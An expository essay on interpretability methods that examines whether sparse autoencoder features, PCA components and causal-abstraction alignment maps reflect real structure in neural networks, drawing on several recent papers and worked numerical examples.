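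f = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

Each feature also has a fixed direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's number and adds up the results:

x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to make this total small over a large collection of text:

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty of strength λ, which favours few active features. TopK SAEs replace the penalty with a rule that keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. This can make the result jump. If the smallest number kept is 2.00 and the next is 1.99, a tiny change in the activations can switch one feature off and another on.

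Without a sparsity requirement, the task would be trivial. For a layer of 768 units, we could use one feature for each unit's positive values and another for its negative values. These 1,536 features would exactly rebuild any activations of any layer of this size, in any network, but about 768 would be active at a time.

The sparsity penalty also affects which features training tends to produce. Suppose a layer has two units with activations (4, 3), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). We can rebuild the activations exactly as 4 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1), or as 5 × (0.8, 0.6). The penalty is 7λ for the two separate features but only 5λ for the single combined feature.

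Training always produces a dictionary, even if the activations have little sparse structure. In that case, the dictionary has a larger error or more active features. The total that training minimizes has many local minima, which are low points that no small adjustment can improve on, and the random starting values affect which one training reaches.

### Same data, different features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed between runs. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, and only about 30% of them were shared across seeds.

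The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so they first paired each feature in one SAE with a counterpart in the other. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave the same counterpart, both with a similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold allows an angle of up to about 46°, but two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04.

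Two SAEs for a smaller model, Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap.

Many of the unshared features still made sense to a reader. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model's description of it scored 0.865 out of 1 for identifying the right texts, even though the feature's similarity to its counterpart was 0.10. But features that appeared in more of the SAEs had better descriptions on average.

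A feature can be missing from a second dictionary because the SAE has divided the same activations differently. For example, we can describe points in three dimensions using the usual axes, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), or these three perpendicular directions:

(2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3

Either set can rebuild every point exactly if we also include the opposite of each direction. But no direction in one set has a similarity above 0.67 to any direction in the other, so the two sets share no features under the 0.7 rule.

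Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence of this in GPT-2. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on the activations of one layer. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is much more overlap than Paulo and Belrose found, but Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and used a different model and dictionary.

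About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The unstable features spanned a smaller space than the stable ones, and this smaller space closely matched across seeds. But it still covered about 60% of the layer's effective dimensions, so many different sets of features could span it.

Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial activations from 100 known features to show that this could produce instability. Eighty features pointed in general directions in a 32-dimensional space, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. The researchers don't claim that every unstable feature in a real model has this cause.

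The networks that do modular addition have a similar ambiguity. For each frequency w, we can describe the position of a number a on the circle by cos(wa) and sin(wa), or by the same two waves shifted by the same amount. Both pairs describe the same plane, which is part of the mechanism, but we choose which pair to use as axes.

Removing unstable features also harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction much less than removing stable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for how rarely they were active.

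Different kinds of SAE vary in stability. These are some of the results for the same GPT-2 layer:

| Type of SAE | Active features | Variance explained | In almost no other run | In almost every other run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparsity penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

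The SAE with a sparsity penalty is the most stable but explains the least variance, even though it has more active features than either TopK SAE. The JumpReLU SAE matches the larger TopK SAE's accuracy with far fewer unstable features.

### Are stable features basic units?

A feature could appear in every run and still be a combination of simpler ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, so that a blue square activates two. A larger SAE can use nine, one for each combination, so that a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combined features, as it favoured (0.8, 0.6) over the two separate axes, and runs with new seeds might keep producing them.

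Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no feature splits into simpler ones. They tested completeness by moving features between SAEs of different sizes. They added features from an SAE with 1,536 features to one with 768. Features unlike any in the smaller SAE tended to reduce the error, so the smaller SAE had missed some information. Features similar to existing ones tended to increase the error, because the SAE counted the same information twice.

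To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It split a feature for "Einstein" into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The split by itself is weak evidence against atomicity, because an SAE decomposes any list of directions it is trained on. But the parts also resembled features in smaller SAEs trained separately on the network's activations. They conclude that simply training larger SAEs is unlikely to produce canonical units, and they are unsure whether such units exist.

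### Making the runs agree

Even an arbitrary decomposition can come out the same each time. For example, everyone who splits a matrix W into A + (W − A) using the same random matrix A gets the same parts.

Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs in 2025 as a more stable kind of SAE. Each direction in the dictionary must be, or lie close to, a weighted average of representative activations. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out that every run in the original experiments started with the same dictionary, built from the centres of clusters in the data, so the runs agreed perfectly before training began.

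Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary SAE the same starting dictionary. These are the average distances between the dictionaries from two runs, where lower numbers mean closer agreement:

| SAE | Image model | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

The shared start was enough to produce the stability, and the archetypal constraint reduced it. In a separate experiment, archetypal SAEs with random starts moved closer together, from a distance of about 0.88 to 0.35, but ordinary SAEs reached 0.17 in the same time. The tests covered only one class of images (rabbits) and one layer of a small language model. Even so, they show why runs must start from different points before their agreement is evidence that the data constrain the result.

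The choice of measure can also exaggerate agreement. If the activations have a large mean, directions near them look alike when measured from zero. In the language model, the cluster centres had an average cosine similarity of 0.362 to one another. After Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean activation, it fell to 0.002.

The same researchers propose a different remedy in *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026). In an ordinary SAE, a feature's encoder weights e and decoder direction d can point in unrelated directions. Aligned training requires e · d = 1 for every feature, so adding d to the activations raises an active feature's number by exactly 1. It does this by training a free list of numbers a and setting

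e = a + ((1 − a · d) / |d|²) d

If a is (0.4, 0.5) and d is (1, 0), for example, then e is (1, 0.5).

This constraint doesn't specify which directions the dictionary should contain, so runs could still disagree. But in tests on Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, aligned SAEs agreed better across seeds than standard ones did, starting early in training. In tests on Gemma and Pythia 160M, aligned SAEs also generally reconstructed the activations better, and almost none of their features were permanently inactive. Greater agreement doesn't prove that the features belong to the network, since any constraint that rules out some dictionaries could produce it.

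### Which measures detect a random network?

Heap and colleagues compared trained and random networks, scoring descriptions of their SAE features in two ways. For the fuzzing score, a language model reads a description and some text with certain words marked, then judges whether those words activated the feature. For the detection score, it tries to pick out, from the description, the texts in which the feature was active. Both these scores and standard measures of reconstruction often failed to distinguish trained networks from random ones.

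| Measure | Trained and random networks compared |
| --- | --- |
| Fuzzing and detection scores | Similar in many settings |
| Variance explained, and cosine similarity between original and rebuilt activations | Broadly similar |
| Range of words that activate a feature | Grew with depth only in trained networks |
| Reappearance across seeds, tested by Gerasimov and colleagues | Many stable features in trained GPT-2, very few in random GPT-2 |

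Heap and colleagues also fed a trained network a new random list of numbers each time a word occurred, so that no word had a consistent code. Fuzzing scores then fell almost to chance. The score therefore measures something, but a consistent code for each word may be enough to produce a high score, and a random network can preserve such a code.

They offer a simple model of how this could happen. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where D is a dictionary of directions and z is a list with only a few large numbers. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so the output is as sparse as the input. In toy experiments, random networks with ReLU units sometimes made their inputs look even sparser. An SAE can therefore find sparse features that come from the text rather than from anything the network learned.

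In GPT-2, checking whether features reappeared across seeds worked better than judging them by their descriptions, which could still score highly after randomisation. Stability is therefore a useful check, but other methods can give stable results that are easy to misread.

### Waves without an oscillation

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. It needs no random seed. Unless two directions have exactly the same variance, everyone who analyses the same data gets the same components, apart from their signs.

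Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, applied it to a path made of random steps. They proved that for a long walk of n steps in a space with far more than n dimensions, the position along component k at step t follows the wave

cos(πkt/n)

and that the component accounts for a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first component therefore traces half a wave and accounts for about 61% of the variance, and the second traces a full wave and accounts for about 15%. Yet nothing in the process oscillates.

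The waves appear because random steps in so many dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular to one another. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between two points on the walk is then proportional to the number of steps between them. This is true of every such walk, and these distances determine how the components change over time, so walks generated from different random seeds produce almost exactly the same waves.

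Researchers using PCA to plot how a network's weights change during training had noticed that two components captured most of the variance. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the variances for an image classifier resembled those of a random walk with a steady drift. So the small number of components doesn't show that training follows a simple path. The essay *the purposeful drunkard* similarly argues that if activations plotted from layer to layer behave like a random walk, the plot reveals no pattern in how the network processes them.

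Smooth signals can cause the same problem. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives an example in which every neuron produces the same bump of activity, z(t), but at a slightly different time. If neuron i has strength aᵢ and a small time shift τᵢ, its activity is approximately

aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

where z′ is the slope of the bump. The slope is positive on the way up and negative on the way down, so PCA can produce a second component that looks like a wave. The next term in the expansion adds another, with more ups and downs.

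Shinn (2023) studied such effects in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*. In a commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) warn that many different datasets can produce similar components because so much of the world changes smoothly over time and space. They add that jPCA, a method for finding rotating patterns in brain activity, can find rotations where none exist.

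The population geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and his colleagues used PCA to map human genetic variation across continents, and interpreted gradients and waves on the maps as traces of particular migrations. But similar waves can arise just because people who live near each other are more alike genetically than people who live far apart. The waves alone are therefore poor evidence for the migrations, though the maps don't rule them out. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) presents versions of PCA that allow for this local similarity.

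In all these cases the components are a valid summary of the data, and they can be stable and few in number, but it is a mistake to infer an oscillating cause from them. To avoid this mistake, we can run the same analysis on artificial data that are equally smooth but lack the proposed cause, just as we would test an SAE on a random network.

### What an unstable decomposition is good for

Some uses of SAEs do need stability. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope of listing all of a model's features to check, for example, that it will never lie. But if a third of one dictionary's features are absent from eight others, a feature's absence from a dictionary is weak evidence that the network lacks it.

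One dictionary may be enough for a narrower task, much as a KAN can predict accurately when the data don't determine its curves. One test in *Aligned Training* trains a classifier to identify people's professions from data in which profession is correlated with gender. Researchers then switch off the SAE features that represent gender and check whether the classifier still works on balanced data. If it does, those features were adequate for the task, even if another seed would have produced different ones. On Gemma, standard SAEs did slightly better on this test than the more stable aligned ones when relatively few features were active.

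Researchers can also combine several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from many SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the ones that recurred most often. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. Some of its features became less stable during that training, which suggests that the less reproducible directions also carry useful information.

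## Is it enough that the parts respond correctly to intervention?

A decomposition can have few terms and come out the same every time without showing how a network gets its answers. Researchers can test the decomposition more directly by changing something inside the network and checking whether the output changes as predicted. For example, setting one unit to zero was enough to tell the three majority networks apart. We knew what each unit in those networks computed. But a trained network often spreads one quantity over many units, so researchers first have to translate the units' activations into the variables of an algorithm. If they can use any translation, almost every network passes the test.

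### Swapping values between inputs

The standard example is the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists use to study reasoning in children and animals. Given four items, the solver must decide whether the first two are equal, whether the last two are equal, and whether those two answers agree. For A, A, B, C, the first two answers are yes and no, so the final answer is no. For A, B, C, D, the first two answers are both no, so the final answer is yes.

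An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, P (whether the first two inputs are equal) and Q (whether the last two are equal), and outputs yes if P and Q have the same value. This algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the network have the same effects as matching interventions on P and Q. Matching the interventions requires an alignment map, which translates the network's activations into values of P and Q.

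Here is a small network for whole numbers from 0 to 100, adapted from one in Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Its first layer has four units:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₄), ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

The first two units add up to the gap a between x₁ and x₂, and the last two add up to the gap b between x₃ and x₄. Later layers compute |a − b| − 0.99(a + b), and the network answers yes if the result is zero or less. A simple alignment map sets P to yes when the first two units are both zero, and Q to yes when the last two are both zero.

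To test the map, we run the network on a base input, 5, 5, 2, 7. P is yes and Q is no, so the network outputs no. We then run it on a source input, 1, 4, 3, 3, for which P is no, and copy the values of the first two units (0 and 3) into the base run. Now a is 3 and b is 5, so the result is 2 − 7.92 = −5.92 and the network outputs yes. The algorithm also outputs yes, because P and Q are now both no.

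Researchers repeat this with many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. For a yes-or-no task with balanced answers, guessing scores about 50%.

### When the variables share units

In Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, a tiny network shows what happens when the variables overlap. It outputs yes if two bits are both 1, and its hidden units are

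h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers yes if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. Suppose h₁ stands for x₁. We take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and copy h₁ from the source to the base. The total is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network answers no, although changing x₁ to 1 should produce a yes.

The algorithm is right but the alignment is wrong, because the hidden units contain the two bits rotated by 20°. If we rotate the activations back, swap the first coordinate and rotate them forward again, the total is 1.88 and the network outputs yes.

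The paper's method, distributed alignment search, uses gradient descent to find the rotation that makes as many swaps as possible give the right result. For a network trained on hierarchical equality, it found a rotation for which 100% of swaps did.

A perfect score doesn't show that the network has already computed the variable. The same researchers trained a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word. They found a perfect alignment for a variable that records whether one word implies the other, as "dog" implies "mammal". But the swapped activations contained the identities of the two words separately, so the model could still work out the relation later. The researchers couldn't split P or Q in the hierarchical equality network into separate items in this way.

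### A map that does the work

A rotation changes the activations only mildly, but with a more flexible map we can find an algorithm in a system that doesn't use that algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit for hierarchical equality with two internal values. D₁ records whether the first two items are equal. D₂ is the final answer, which the circuit computes from all four items in one step. The output copies D₂, and D₁ affects nothing.

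We can still recover P and Q. P is D₁, and Q is yes whenever D₁ and D₂ match:

| First two equal (P) | Last two equal (Q) | D₁ | D₂ | Do D₁ and D₂ match? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | 1 | 1 | yes |
| yes | no | 1 | 0 | no |
| no | yes | 0 | 0 | yes |
| no | no | 0 | 1 | no |

Suppose P is yes and Q is no, and we want to change only P. The new values, no and no, correspond to D₁ = 0 and D₂ = 1, so we have to change both D₁ and D₂. The output then switches to yes, as the algorithm predicts. All other swaps work too, so the score is 100%. But the output changed only because we followed the map and overwrote D₂, which is the final answer. Changing D₁ alone would not have changed the output.

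### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this trick is available very widely. They allow the alignment map to be any invertible function of each layer's activations. A perfect map then exists between any network and any algorithm for the task, on five assumptions:

1. We could put all possible inputs in a numbered list, even an infinite one. This is true of texts and digital images.
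2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that produces it.
4. The network has enough layers and units to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof builds the map layer by layer. The second assumption implies that each pattern of activations identifies the input that produced it. The map turns each pattern into a list of real numbers, one per coordinate, and gives different patterns different numbers in every coordinate. The numbers can't run out, because there are more real numbers than places in any numbered list. Any single coordinate therefore identifies the whole input, so we can read P from one coordinate and Q from another.

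Now we swap the coordinate for P. The result mixes code numbers from two inputs. For most pairs of inputs, this mixture never occurs when the network runs normally, so we can choose which activations the map turns it back into. The swapped coordinate identifies the source and a spare coordinate identifies the base, so we can work out what the algorithm would output and choose activations that make the network produce it. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. Because the network is continuous, there are infinitely many, so every mixture can have its own and the map remains invertible.

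The network never has to compare P with Q, because the map already contains the result of every comparison. The map is a lookup table, like the outer functions in Kolmogorov's formula.

Most of the assumptions are realistic. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second one with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. They also ran 1.28 million random inputs through a small trained network, ten times over, and never found two with the same activations.

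### Aligning networks that can't do the task

To see whether training could find such maps, Sutter and colleagues tried several kinds and tested them on new swaps. Some could only pick out individual units, some were linear (rotations and reflections), and some were non-linear, built from reversible neural networks with up to ten layers.

The first task was hierarchical equality, using networks with three hidden layers of 16 units. With linear maps, the score for P and Q was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which suggests that the network no longer represents the two answers separately there. With non-linear maps, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer. In untrained networks with random weights, the most complex map still scored over 80%.

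One algorithm was harder to align. It stores a copy of the first item and does everything else in a single step, and it scored around 50% whatever the map. The theorem covers this algorithm too, and when there were only 1,000 training swaps, a non-linear map did score over 99% on them. With 1.28 million, it scored no more than 55% even on the training data. Sutter and colleagues think the map was too small for such a complicated function. This was the only algorithm for which reversible networks couldn't learn the required maps, though Geiger, Harding and Icard mention the failure without that qualification.

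The next test used the Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In a sentence about Juana and Kristi that ends "Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm records in one variable whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, then uses that variable to choose the name. Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet non-linear maps scored 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. They also aligned the algorithm with the two smaller models after training, though less accurately.

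A score can be higher than the model's own accuracy because it counts only runs in which researchers have swapped something, and in those runs the answer can come from the map.

The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout training, including at the start. The linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's performance and approached 100% only at the end.

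The most revealing experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. The task has three pairs of items, and the answer is yes if pairs 1 and 2 both match or pairs 2 and 3 both match. One algorithm computes these two ANDs and then combines them with an OR. Another first computes whether pair 1 or pair 3 matches, then combines the result with pair 2. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use each algorithm, with its variables in fixed sets of units in the second layer. These are the scores for that layer:

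| Algorithm the network was trained to use | Map | Score for that algorithm | Score for the rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ANDs first | Single units or linear | Perfect | About 75% |
| ANDs first | Non-linear | Nearly perfect | Almost the same |
| OR first | Single units or linear | Perfect | About 65% |
| OR first | Non-linear | Perfect | Perfect |

The non-linear maps could not tell which algorithm a network used, even though the researchers had put it there themselves.

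### One network, many algorithms

Flexible maps are not the only problem. Méloux and colleagues allowed no rotations and required each variable to correspond to its own set of units, with certain activations counting as 0 and others as 1. Their networks had two inputs and two hidden layers of two to five units, which made them small enough to search almost exhaustively.

The researchers found hundreds of labellings for each working XOR circuit, but these only had to agree with the units' activations. They also tested alignments in the same network by swapping values. They tried just two algorithms for XOR and found 159 perfect alignments, including some for each.

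As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700, and that of labelled circuits from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. The circuit counts are underestimates because the search skipped circuits that kept most of the network.

Some of these explanations are less different than the counts suggest. In another XOR network, 4 of 56 possible formulas passed the test. Two of them were

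(A or B) and not (A and B)

not ((A and B) or not (A or B))

Two of the formulas are the same except that some labels are reversed, and they used the same units. The other two were also a matching pair, and they added a redundant step. Each formula still fitted the network in at least two places.

Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but using more than four gates made no further significant difference. The problem also persisted in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. In its last few layers, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 circuits that worked on their own.

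Having several explanations of a network may not matter if we only want to predict or control it, since any that pass the relevant tests will do. It does matter if we want to know which algorithm the network uses.

### Does a rock compute?

Philosophers met this problem long before neural networks were common. An early proposal was that a physical system carries out a computation if we can map its states to the computation's states so that the two sequences match. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that this makes computation trivial. For example, a rock warming in the sun passes through a series of different states. We can pair the first with the first state of a chess program, the second with the second, and so on. Under this proposal, the rock runs the program, but only because we wrote the list of pairs.

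David Chalmers replied that an implementation needs more structure. A program's state has several components, such as the digits held in a calculator's memory, and each component must correspond to its own part of the physical system. Those parts must also affect one another as the program requires, including in situations that never arise. Our list of pairs doesn't specify what the rock would do if one component of its state were different.

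Geiger, Harding and Icard regard Sutter and colleagues' theorem as an even stronger triviality argument, because its maps do meet causal requirements. Each variable has its own coordinate, and swapping that coordinate has the right effect. Someone defending Chalmers could object that these coordinates are not separate physical parts, since each depends on a whole layer. But requiring separate parts would also rule out the AND network, whose two bits share both hidden units. It would rule out the trained hierarchical equality network too, because researchers found no perfect alignment there without a rotation.

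Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the permissive definition of implementation. Even a contrived map gives us real control, because we can use it to change the network so that its output matches the algorithm's. On Woodward's account of explanation, the map also lets us answer every what-if question we could ask about the algorithm. But they argue that a good explanation must do more, and in particular must help us predict what the system will do in new situations.

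### Restricting the maps

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues recommend this when there is reason to think that a network stores the relevant variables linearly. This restriction would rule out the contrived map for D₁ and D₂, since no linear map can check whether two bits match.

There is some reason to expect linear storage, since layers typically begin with weighted sums and can easily use information stored this way. But networks don't have to store everything in the most convenient form. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, trained to repeat a series of symbols. These networks store each symbol's identity in the direction of a vector of activations and its position in the series in the vector's magnitude. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no non-linear variable of this kind in a pretrained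 large language model, but much of the research on language models assumes linear storage, so it might have missed one.

Linear maps identified the right algorithm in the networks with three pairs of items, but this doesn't settle the question either, because the training procedure had placed the variables in fixed units, where a linear map was bound to find them.

A low linear score is also ambiguous. In ordinary networks trained on the same task, the linear score for the ANDs-first algorithm rose early in training and then fell in the last two layers, while the non-linear score stayed nearly perfect. Sutter and colleagues suggest the networks may have switched from linear to non-linear storage, but the networks may instead have stopped using the algorithm. The linear maps can't distinguish these possibilities, and the non-linear maps would probably have scored well in both cases.

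We could allow non-linear maps but penalise complicated ones. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map, and researchers who use probes had the same debate without resolving it. Any limit on complexity reflects a view about how complicated a network's storage can be, so we can't justify a limit without the kind of assumption we hoped to avoid.

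### Testing the maps on new inputs

The other remedy is to require that a map work on inputs unlike those used to find it. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing the map, they could no longer align the algorithm with the randomly initialised 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100% and the linear map scored reasonably well. This test distinguished the trained model from the random one without assuming that models store information linearly.

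Geiger, Harding and Icard explain why such tests matter. Suppose a child solves the hierarchical equality task with shapes and faces, and we think she does it by working out P and Q. If she can also tell up from down, we should expect her to solve the task with arrows. If she can't solve it with arrows, she may be recognising sameness only among shapes and faces. They cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would handle changed versions of a task.

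However, a map can also generalise because the map, rather than the network, has learned the algorithm. In the hierarchical equality experiments, the items were lists of random numbers, so nearly all the test inputs were new. The maps for random networks still scored over 80%. The non-linear maps that fitted the wrong algorithm to the networks with three pairs of items also did so on new inputs.

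The result therefore depends on how different the new inputs are. The map for the random Pythia model worked on new sentences but failed on new names, and a map trained on many more names might pass that test too. To choose a suitable test, we have to decide which inputs the network should treat the same way, which depends on what we think the task is. Requiring a map to work on new inputs is easier to defend than requiring it to be linear, because we don't have to decide how the network stores information.

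This test can still reject a correct explanation. A network might use P and Q only for the kinds of item it saw in training. A map that fails on other items would then still correctly describe the network's normal behaviour.

Fitting the same kind of map to a random network, as researchers do with SAEs, helps show how much of a score comes from the map. But a gap between the trained and random networks' scores doesn't necessarily mean that one of them uses the algorithm. The two smallest Pythia models scored lower after training than before, and Sutter and colleagues suggest that training had made the information the map needed harder to extract.

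## Must a person be able to follow the decomposition?

Even a decomposition that responds correctly to every intervention may be too long or too strange for anyone to follow. When researchers ask for a tractable decomposition, they may want one that is short enough to write down, easy to compute with, or clear enough that a person can use it to predict what the network will do. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, most interpretability methods aim for short descriptions. But a short description may still be hard to use or understand.

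### Three accounts of a chess ending

Suppose a network judges chess positions in which White has a king and a pawn and Black has only a king. It always answers correctly whether White can force a win. We could account for its answers in three ways:

| Account | Length | Work for each position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "It answers yes if White can force a win" | One sentence | A search through many sequences of moves |
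| A table of every position and its answer | About 49 kilobytes | One lookup |
| Rules of thumb, such as how to tell whether Black's king can catch the pawn | A page or two | A few seconds' thought |

The sentence is the shortest, but the reader has to do all the work. The table is the easiest for a computer to use, but it has nearly 400,000 entries, and nobody would learn much by reading them. Most people could use the rules of thumb, but the rules have exceptions. None of the three describes what happens inside the network.

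The same conflict arises when we look inside a model. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model with 8,192 hidden units in each layer, only eight of which can be active at a time. They then trained a block of 1,024 ordinary units to imitate one of these layers, with a relative squared error of about 8%. The imitation has an eighth as many weights, but each of its units mixes the roles of many original units. By their measure, about 150 original units accounted for 80% of the activity of a typical unit in the imitation. One unit combined four unrelated patterns, including ones for body parts and expressions of time.

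The imitation has fewer weights, but describing the original's activity on a single input takes far fewer bits. Naming its eight active units takes 8 × 13 = 104 bits, and recording their values to 8 bits each takes another 64, for a total of 168. Recording the imitation's 1,024 values at the same accuracy takes 8,192 bits.

### Counting bits

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) try to turn the search for a good explanation into a calculation. They represent a network as a diagram of connected boxes, each standing for a function. We can describe a box from its place in the diagram or from what it computes. Their central requirement is that these descriptions agree, so two boxes that compute the same thing must get the same description.

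This requirement is weak, because describing every box as "a mathematical function" satisfies it. Gauderis and colleagues therefore also require that someone could rebuild each box from its description, to within a chosen error. In the counting network for majority, for example, ReLU(t − 1) outputs 0, 0, 1 and 2 as the number of yes votes rises from 0 to 3. The label "at least two votes are yes" fails because nobody could recover the output 2 from it. The best description is the shortest one that is accurate enough.

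They illustrate the count with a linear classifier that turns 64 input numbers into two scores for animals and two for colours. Each weight costs 8 bits, and each box or connection costs 16:

| Diagram | Boxes and connections | Weights | Total bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One box for everything | 48 | 2,048 | 2,096 |
| Separate animal and colour boxes that share an intermediate step | 160 | 1,664 | 1,824 |
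| The same, but colour no longer uses the shared step | 144 | 1,600 | 1,744 |

The last diagram is the shortest of the three and also the clearest, since it separates the two tasks, but we can shorten it further. The animal scores come from two boxes in a row, which turn 32 numbers into four and then into two. Because both boxes are linear, one box with 64 weights can replace them, which reduces the total to 1,136 bits. This hides the four intermediate numbers, which the classifier does compute. We can merge the boxes if only the final output has to match the original, but not if each box has to match separately. Gauderis and colleagues point out that box-by-box matching has its own drawback, because it misses any regularity that spans several boxes.

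Gauderis and colleagues' bit count also omits the bits needed to connect each box to concepts the reader already has. When these are included, rewriting a diagram improves the explanation only if it saves at least as many bits in the diagram as it adds in these connections. Gauderis and colleagues regard the number of connection bits as subjective and don't calculate it. In the example, they state without calculation that separating the colour path doesn't increase it.

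They do prove that every shorter diagram gives a more concise explanation, provided that we count bits so that a shorter diagram is never harder to interpret than a longer one. The guarantee follows almost immediately from this condition, so the difficulty is finding a count that meets it, which requires knowing what people find easy to interpret. They suggest giving shorter codes to diagrams with few connections or a clear hierarchy, in the hope that people understand these more easily.

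A second assumption is meant to keep the diagrams from becoming enormous. Any efficiently computable function can be built from small functions with a few inputs each, and the number of small functions grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. But this is another decomposition that exists for a wide class of functions, so it doesn't show that a trained network uses those small functions, and there could still be billions of them. Gauderis and colleagues also acknowledge that standard measures of description length assume a reader with unlimited computing power. For such a reader, the one-sentence account of the chess network would be ideal.

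### Splitting the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues aim for short descriptions of the weights that a network uses on each input. Each part of their decomposition reads one number from the activations it receives and adds a multiple of one fixed direction to the output. A second network estimates how important each part is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the parts and the estimates to keep five quantities small:

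1. The change in the model's output when we weaken unimportant parts by random amounts. We may weaken a part with importance 0 by any amount, but we must leave a part with importance 1 alone.
2. The same change when an optimiser looks for the most damaging amounts.
3. The total importance of all the parts for each token.
4. An extra penalty for parts that are important for many tokens, which discourages a single part from doing several unrelated jobs.
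5. The difference between the original weights and the sum of the parts.

The first two are meant to exclude a trivial solution. For every text in the training data, we could invent a part that produces the right output for that text on its own, then add one more part to make the sum equal the original weights. We could do this for any network without looking inside it, and the result would be a lookup table. It would work perfectly as long as we switched off all the unimportant parts together, but any we left on would interfere and spoil the output.

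In the 67-million-parameter language model, the method split 24 weight matrices into about 10,000 active parts, of which about 205 mattered for a typical token. Some parts had clear roles. One responded to words such as "there" and "it" when a verb like "is" was likely to follow. A pair of parts directed attention to recent tokens across several attention heads, so studying one head at a time would have revealed only a piece of the mechanism.

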